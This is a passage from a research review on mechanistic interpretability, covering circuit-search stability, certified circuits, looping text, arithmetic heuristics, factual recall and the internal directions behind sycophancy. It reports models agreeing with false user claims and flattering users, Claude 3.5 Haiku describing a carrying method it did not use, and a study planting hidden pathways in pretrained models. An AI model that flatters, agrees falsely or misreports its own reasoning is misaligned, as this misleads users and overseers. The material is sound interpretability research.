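The choice of search method seems to matter less. EAP-IG selected largely different edges from ACDC (overlap of 0.28 to 0.60), but its circuits had an own-band advantage of at most 4.6 points. All the evidence comes from one family of models and two simple tasks. Copying random words also leaves little room for a second strategy, so the study is stronger evidence that one mechanism can yield many circuits than of how often this happens elsewhere.

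### Why searches return different circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for finding different circuits for the same behaviour. The search may be unstable, several subgraphs may describe one computation equally well, or the model may contain several independent routes. They find direct support for the first two but not for the third.

Méloux and colleagues measured the instability of EAP-IG in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They resampled each dataset 100 times, allowing repeated examples, and searched for a circuit each time. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561. It was higher with newly generated prompts (0.790) and with paraphrases (0.799).

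Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. In one task, the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt. Two versions of EAP-IG, which differed in how they combined scores across examples and in their replacement values, returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the instruction-tuned Llama. The circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8. This threshold is sensible for claims about particular edges, but it may be too strict for claims about mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4B, repeated searches on the same band found circuits that overlapped by only 0.385 but performed equally well on each other's test prompts.

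Better scoring can remove some of the instability. Wu and colleagues propose a variant of EAP-IG called CEAP. Suppose the value on an edge rises by 9 in the first half of the path from the altered prompt to the original, and by 1 in the second half. Each unit of the rise adds one unit to the output in the first half and nothing in the second, so the edge changes the output by 9. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the average sensitivity, which gives 10 × 0.5 = 5. CEAP multiplies the rise in each half by the sensitivity in that half and adds the results, which gives 9 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 9. Across several models and tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

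Wu and colleagues also explain that a circuit's faithfulness can vary widely between prompts because it is measured relative to the full model's effect. Suppose the full model's effect is 0.60 on one prompt and 0.02 on another, and the circuit misses these by 0.06 and 0.04. The relative errors are 10% and 200%, even though the second miss is smaller. The most extreme scores in their data came from prompts on which the full model's effect was close to zero.

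They also describe an attempt to encourage plural verbs in one sentence by patching a circuit found on another, which encouraged singular verbs instead. This functional failure is more relevant to mechanisms than low overlap, but it is a single example.

### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* makes the strongest case that a model contains many mechanisms for one task. It found its two barely overlapping IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small by penalising edges that an earlier circuit used. Even without the penalty, the circuits from 20 searches with different random starting points had only 20 edges in common, although the average circuit had 987.

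However, a small intersection is weak evidence. If each search has a 90% chance of finding a given edge, that edge will appear in all 20 circuits only about 12% of the time. In the copying study, too, the edges shared by every condition were often insufficient, while those shared by most conditions were enough.

The result also depends on the search objective. With edge pruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 0.340 when the objective was to match the model's output probabilities, but by only 0.064 when it was just to favour the right name. Many subgraphs can pick the right name without behaving like the model in other respects.

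Removing either of the two IOI circuits from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve. Yet over 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. This is evidence against the circuits being independent routes, because if they were, the model should keep working with one removed. Perhaps the few shared edges are essential, or the rest of the model interferes once one circuit is gone. Either way, a circuit that works in isolation need not be a separate mechanism in the intact model.

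### Certifying stable circuits

Researchers can build provably stable circuits instead of measuring instability afterwards. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this with any existing search method.

1. Make many smaller datasets by deleting each example with probability p.
2. Run the search on each one.
3. Include an edge if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the circuits, and exclude it if it is absent from more than τ.
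4. Abstain on the remaining edges, which leaves them out of the circuit.

With high statistical confidence, every decision to include or exclude an edge then stays the same after any r changes to the original dataset, where a change adds, deletes or replaces one example and

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, log 0.55 / log 0.9 is about 5.7, so the decisions stay the same under any five changes. In GPT-2 Small, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

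The guarantee covers small changes to the dataset, not a different search method or a new kind of prompt. It also cannot be used to detect a merged circuit like the one for addition and boxes, because changing five examples would hardly affect the mixture.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses methods for mathematically verifying neural networks to prove that a circuit holds up across continuous ranges of inputs and replacement values, and that it is minimal in one of several senses. Such a proof does not establish whether a different circuit would do equally well.

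### Applying the tests to earlier cases

The copying study suggests checking three things before attributing two circuits to different mechanisms: whether they overlap less than circuits found by repeated searches on one condition, whether each fails on the other's condition when tested at edge level, and whether other interventions also separate them.

| Circuits compared | Less overlap than repeated searches | Failure on the other condition | Other evidence of separation |
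|---|---|---|---|
| Two known rules | Yes, 0.211 against 0.789 | Yes | Ablation of component groups |
| Word-frequency bands | Barely, by 0.013 to 0.032 | No, on average | None |
| Task versions that failed to transfer either way | Yes, median 0.45 against 0.58 | Partial | None |
| First and second recall predictions | Unknown | Yes | Out-of-distribution prompts |

The seven pairs of task versions for which Rai and colleagues found no transfer in either direction resemble the known rules more than the frequency bands do. Their circuits overlap less than circuits found on two halves of one version's data. In the copying results, repeated searches found different edges that transferred equally well, which makes it less likely that unlucky searches caused the failures. Still, most of the borrowed circuits recovered more than half of the model's effect, whereas one known rule's edges contributed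 nothing to the other. The versions in these pairs therefore probably share some computation. Repeating the search several times on each version and testing only the edges that most searches select would show whether the failures persist.

Daniels and colleagues' recall circuits clearly meet the transfer criterion, but their lack of shared edges adds little evidence because the searches were not repeated. The search also rewarded accurate predictions instead of agreement with the full model, and this kind of objective produced the least consistent IOI circuits. The results on out-of-distribution prompts are separate evidence that the two predictions use different information, but an ablation like the one in the two-rule control is still missing.

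## Repetition, arithmetic and factual recall in pretrained language models

The copying study varied the input and found one mechanism behind every version of the task. Other researchers start from something a pretrained model already does, such as repeating text in a loop or adding two numbers correctly, and ask whether different mechanisms can produce the same output. Some only observe the model, while others intervene on it.

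### Text that loops

Language models sometimes repeat a phrase over and over, especially under *greedy decoding*, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanation, one based on repetitive training text and the other on copying circuits such as induction heads. Both can be correct, since the training text may explain why a model learned to copy, and the circuit may explain how the repetition continues once it starts.

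Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, asked whether loops have more than one internal cause. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and had it continue each one by greedy decoding. It fell into a loop 82% of the time. They kept the openings that led to loops as *natural* prompts, and if the loop began later, they added the model's text up to that point. For each natural prompt, they made an *in-context* prompt containing only the looped text, written twice. Every in-context prompt produced the same loop as its natural partner, token for token.

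In one pair, the natural prompt is "Justice League Doom Movie 720p HD Free Download", which leads the model to repeat the line "Mortal Kombat: Legacy 720p HD Free Download". The in-context prompt is the Mortal Kombat line.

The outputs matched on natural and in-context prompts, but the model assigned them different probabilities. On natural prompts, the looped tokens had a high probability from the start, while on in-context prompts their probability began low and rose steeply. The conditions became more alike after about two repetitions. Much of the early difference comes from how the researchers built the prompts. The natural loop is by definition the model's most probable continuation of its prompt, whereas the first copy in the in-context prompt is the same text without the passage that made it probable.

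Mahaut and Franzon then estimated how much each attention head favours the token that continues the loop over the most likely token that would end it. A positive value means that the head favours continuing the loop.

| Head in Pythia-1.4B | Natural prompts | In-context prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | Peaks at the second repetition, then fades | Stays strong, reaching 0.15 |
| 9.9 | Peaks at the second repetition, then declines slowly | Declines faster and becomes negative |
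| 8.12 | Settles around 0.15 | Negative |
| 10.2 | Never above 0.05 | About 0.15 |

Heads 4.4 and 9.9 seem to belong to a copying mechanism that operates in both conditions. It starts later on natural prompts, probably because the text must contain two copies before there is a pattern to continue. The other two heads behave differently in the two conditions. Across the rest of the network, most heads push towards the loop to some degree on natural prompts, but on in-context prompts most are close to neutral and a few push against it more strongly with each repetition.

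This evidence is observational, so it shows which token a head's output favours but not whether the loop depends on that head. Only the natural prompts contain an ordinary passage before the loop, and head 8.12 might be reacting to that passage without belonging to a second looping mechanism. Putting an unrelated passage before the in-context prompts would test this. The contrast also depends on the model, since Pythia-70M relied on the same two heads in both conditions.

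The researchers also replaced greedy decoding with *top-p sampling*, which picks at random from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Once a prompt contained several copies of the looped text, in-context loops stayed almost the same even at high values of p. Natural prompts still led to loops, but often different ones. In the film example, the in-context prompt produced the Mortal Kombat line at p = 0.2, 0.6 and 1, while the natural prompt produced a Justice League line at 0.2 and no loop at 1.

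Sampling changes how the model's probabilities become text but leaves its components unchanged. A single mechanism could produce both results if its predictions were less certain for a few tokens on natural prompts. One unexpected token is enough to break a loop, and averaging over a cycle of about 25 tokens would hide those less certain predictions. The study also included no out-of-distribution test, and its prompts cannot be used to distinguish between mechanisms because they were chosen to produce identical outputs.

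The missing experiment is an ablation of the condition-specific heads. If there are two mechanisms, removing head 8.12 should disrupt natural loops more than in-context ones, and removing head 10.2 should do the reverse. Removing heads 4.4 and 9.9 should weaken both kinds of loop, but natural ones mainly from the second repetition on. Many heads support natural loops, so removing one may have little effect. The experiment should therefore also remove groups of heads and compare the effects with those of removing random groups of the same size.

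*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) comes closest. It reports that ablating induction heads when repetition begins makes repetitive output less frequent, but that ablating random heads also does this somewhat. This doesn't establish whether the two kinds of loop depend on different heads.

According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), Mahaut and Franzon also found that natural looping appears very early in training, with attention collapsing onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. They found that the circuit for in-context copying develops late. Separate mechanisms would explain this difference, but as with the recall task, timing alone doesn't show that the mechanisms are separate.

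### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

A model could get sums right by memorising them or by learning a general procedure such as column addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3 8B and three other models do something in between. The study used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", where every number, including the answer, is a single token.

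Patching showed that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward blocks in the middle and late layers produce the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those blocks were enough to keep faithfulness high.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers. Together, such neurons can produce the answer to 226 − 68 without any one of them computing it. Suppose a second neuron raises the logits of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 140 to 165. The first two neurons both raise the logits of 158, 168 and 178, but only 158 is also in the third neuron's range. Nikankin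 and colleagues call such a collection a *bag of heuristics*.

They assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic, then tested the types by ablation. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, out of 95, on problems that fit that type's pattern, and by less on other problems. In another test, they identified the neurons whose heuristics applied to a particular problem. Removing these lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with other heuristics.

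The evidence is therefore causal, and it also covers part of training. In saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 onwards, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer always brought accuracy close to zero. The heuristics do not seem to have replaced an earlier mechanism within that period.

The model's mistakes were harder to explain. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, although their combined support for the right answer was slightly lower.

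Each heuristic contributes to the answer but does not determine it alone, so whether to call the bag of heuristics many mechanisms or one mechanism with many parts is mostly a choice of description. The heuristic types are also partly a matter of choice, because the researchers defined them after looking at the neurons and accepted a match if the overlap exceeded 60%. They ran no out-of-distribution test. Longer numbers would be a natural test, because column addition works for numbers of any length, while a neuron for results between 150 and 180 works only in that range. But longer numbers also take more than one token, so a failure could have another cause.

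### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They approximated the model's feed-forward blocks with 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret. Their map of how the active features influenced one another shows two parallel paths.

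1. The rough path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
2. The exact path looks only at the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 indicates that the sum ends in 5.
3. The results come together at the end. The closest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 85, which is 7 away, and 95, which is 3 away, so the answer is 95.

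The map describes an approximation of the model, so it needs to be checked in the model itself. Anthropic's researchers checked it by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Reversing the features for a last digit disrupted the exact path and left the rough one mostly intact, while reversing the features for rough size did the opposite. This is a double dissociation between internal steps rather than tasks. When the researchers reversed the feature for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which kept the tens digit but changed the ones digit.

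Neither path can produce 95 by itself, so the two are not alternative methods of addition. They differ in this from Llama-2-7B's two ways of copying an English word, either of which seems to be enough. They look more like two of the families of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe, one for ranges and one for remainders.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year, which is 1995, or 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is causal evidence that the model uses the same step in two different kinds of text. It isn't an out-of-distribution test, since citations are common in training data.

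When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the features behind its answer were the same as before, with no sign of carrying. The model's account is partly right, since the exact path does use a memorised fact about 6 and 9, but the tens digit came from the rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe addition from explanations in its training text, but learns to add by being trained to produce the answers. A model's own report is therefore poor evidence for choosing between candidate mechanisms.

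These results come from a selected example. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their maps for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### One adder for several kinds of problem

A model may solve "7 + 5 =" but fail on a word problem that requires the same sum. This could mean that it has a separate arithmetic circuit for each format, or that one circuit serves both but sometimes receives poor input. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared sums written in symbols, in Python code and as word problems, using three Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The sets of most important neurons for the three formats overlapped most at 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Neurons added beyond that range were more specific to one format.

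Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and patched the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the errors, including over 97% of those in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

However, the patch may carry a finished answer, like a patch made too late in the entity-binding experiments. It covers layers from 16 onwards, and in Llama 3 8B a simple classifier can already read the answer from the last position at around that depth. A control that patches activations from a different sum doesn't rule this out, because a finished answer to a different sum would also be wrong for the original sum.

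The result does support a shared final stage, but earlier stages may still differ. Naganna and colleagues cite a study in which the attention connections that deliver the numbers in simple sums failed on word problems and code.

Having the same format does not seem to be enough for two tasks to share a circuit. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared circuits for linguistic and arithmetic tasks in five models. The similarity between two circuits depended mostly on whether both tasks were linguistic or both arithmetic, and less on shared vocabulary or sentence structure.

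The sharing may extend beyond arithmetic. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that helps with ordinary sums and with calculations involving weekdays and months. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model appears to convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

The model represents each number by its position on several circles, one each for the remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. On these circles, 17 has the positions 1, 2, 7 and 17. To add 6 and 8, the neurons work on all the circles in parallel, which gives the remainders of the sum as 0, 4, 4 and 14.

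Goodfire's causal evidence is that moving the sum along all the circles at once changed the month in the model's answer. The researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to get this effect, so they call the story "compelling, but incomplete". *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted hidden pathways in pretrained models and found that optimised interventions used these pathways whenever they were easier to exploit than the natural mechanism. Checking whether later layers respond as they do on ordinary inputs would help rule out the possibility that Goodfire's intervention also bypassed the natural mechanism.

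The remainders may describe the same heuristics in another way. A neuron that promotes answers ending in 5 could be using the circle for remainders after division by 10. Neighbouring numbers lie close together on the circle for 100, so it could give the answer's approximate size, and the circles for smaller divisors could then determine its exact value. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular representations as part of a wider mechanism, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified account of arithmetic an open problem.

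### Facts from several sources

Before the work on heuristics, Chughtai and colleagues reported that models also recall facts by adding up partial evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, they found two contributors besides the heads that favour things related to the Colosseum and the heads that favour countries in general. *Mixed heads* attend to both the subject and the question and provide both kinds of evidence, and feed-forward blocks raise the logits of many possible answers.

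They call a computation *additive* if several components independently support the right answer, each favours a different set of answers, and combining them boosts the right answer even when no single component ranks it first. Their toy example is a test for divisibility by 6. One part of a network adds 1 if a number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the network outputs "yes" if the total exceeds 1.5. The number 12 scores 2 and passes, while 8 and 9 score 1 each and fail.

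The partial evidence can be irrelevant to the question. In a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, some heads still increase the score for "basketball" because they retrieve his sport whatever the question is. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that adding up several simple contributions may be easier for models than carrying out one longer chain of steps.

Most of their evidence is observational. They measured each component's direct contribution to the logits, and split each head's contribution by the tokens it came from. They also patched the strongest relation heads, which respond to the question, and performance did not fall on average. This suggests that these heads don't depend on the subject, but it doesn't suggest that recall depends on the heads. They used ordinary factual statements as prompts and ran no out-of-distribution test.

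The paper arrives at four mechanisms by counting types of component. If mechanisms are distinguished by the information they use, there are two, one based on the subject and one based on the question, and the mixed heads take part in both. These two mechanisms are not completely independent, because some information about the subject reaches the words of the question, where mixed heads can pick it up.

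Anthropic's researchers later traced how a small 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and again found one path from the name and another from the word "sport". They added causal evidence by ablating each path's features separately, which greatly reduced the support for "basketball" but changed the other path's features less.

A model can answer some factual questions in two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, along with a shortcut that skips Texas. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the two-step path can determine the answer. The swap doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes when the model runs normally. Ortu and colleagues found that answers from the prompt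 can also compete with recalled facts.

### Agreeing and praising

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user excessively. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) asked whether sycophancy has a single internal cause. They compared three kinds of response, using questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer.

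- *Sycophantic agreement* repeats a false claim by the user, for instance that 18 − 12 is 5.
- *Genuine agreement* repeats a true one.
- *Sycophantic praise* flatters the user, whether or not the answer is right.

The direction for each kind of response in the model's internal space is the average activation on responses of that kind minus the average activation on all other responses. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but nearly perpendicular by layer 25, at about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

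They then added multiples of these directions to the model's activations. The table shows, in percentage points, the average change in the targeted behaviour over all layers and the average of the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Model | Target | Change in target | Largest other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
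| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

This evidence is causal, and for praise it is fairly convincing. It is weaker for the two kinds of agreement because the unaltered model accepted every true claim and almost no false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore increased sycophantic agreement and decreased genuine agreement, but a single tendency to agree would give the same results. Strengthening it would make the model accept more false claims, while the model already accepted every true one. Weakening it would make the model reject some true claims, with little effect on false ones because it already rejected nearly all of them.

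The separate directions have a similar alternative explanation. Suppose the model represents only whether a response agrees with the user, along a direction u, and whether the response is correct, along a perpendicular direction v. If all four combinations are equally common, the method gives directions proportional to

sycophantic agreement: u − v  
genuine agreement: u + v

Their cosine similarity is

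(|u|² − |v|²) / (|u|² + |v|²)

In early layers, where the model has not yet computed which answer is correct, v is close to zero and the similarity is close to 1. The similarity falls to 0 once u and v are equally long. A single representation of agreement, shared by both kinds, and another of correctness would produce roughly the pattern the researchers observed. They would also explain why removing one direction from the later layers left the other kind of agreement detectable.

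A harder set of questions about common misconceptions gives better evidence. The unaltered Qwen3-30B often agreed with false claims on these questions, so sycophantic agreement could rise or fall. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the next most affected one. The ratio was 2.9 for steering along the genuine agreement direction. A single tendency to agree does not easily explain why each direction mainly changed the matching behaviour.

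The results were mixed in longer conversations where a user keeps pressing a false belief. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, while steering towards genuine agreement made it give in 0.02 turns earlier. But the two directions increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10. These conversations extend the findings to more realistic data, but they aren't inputs on which two specified mechanisms would produce different outputs.

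Agreement and praise are different outputs, so they are better described as two behaviours that share the name "sycophancy" than as one behaviour with two mechanisms. Finding different directions for them is useful to anyone who wants to reduce sycophancy, since reducing flattery may leave false agreement unchanged. To study whether one behaviour has several mechanisms, the relevant comparison is between agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims, because in both the model repeats what the user said. A more decisive test would estimate separate directions for agreement and correctness, then steer along the agreement direction alone, using questions where the model accepts some but not all of the true claims and some but not all of the false ones. If the two kinds of agreement share a mechanism, they should rise and fall together.
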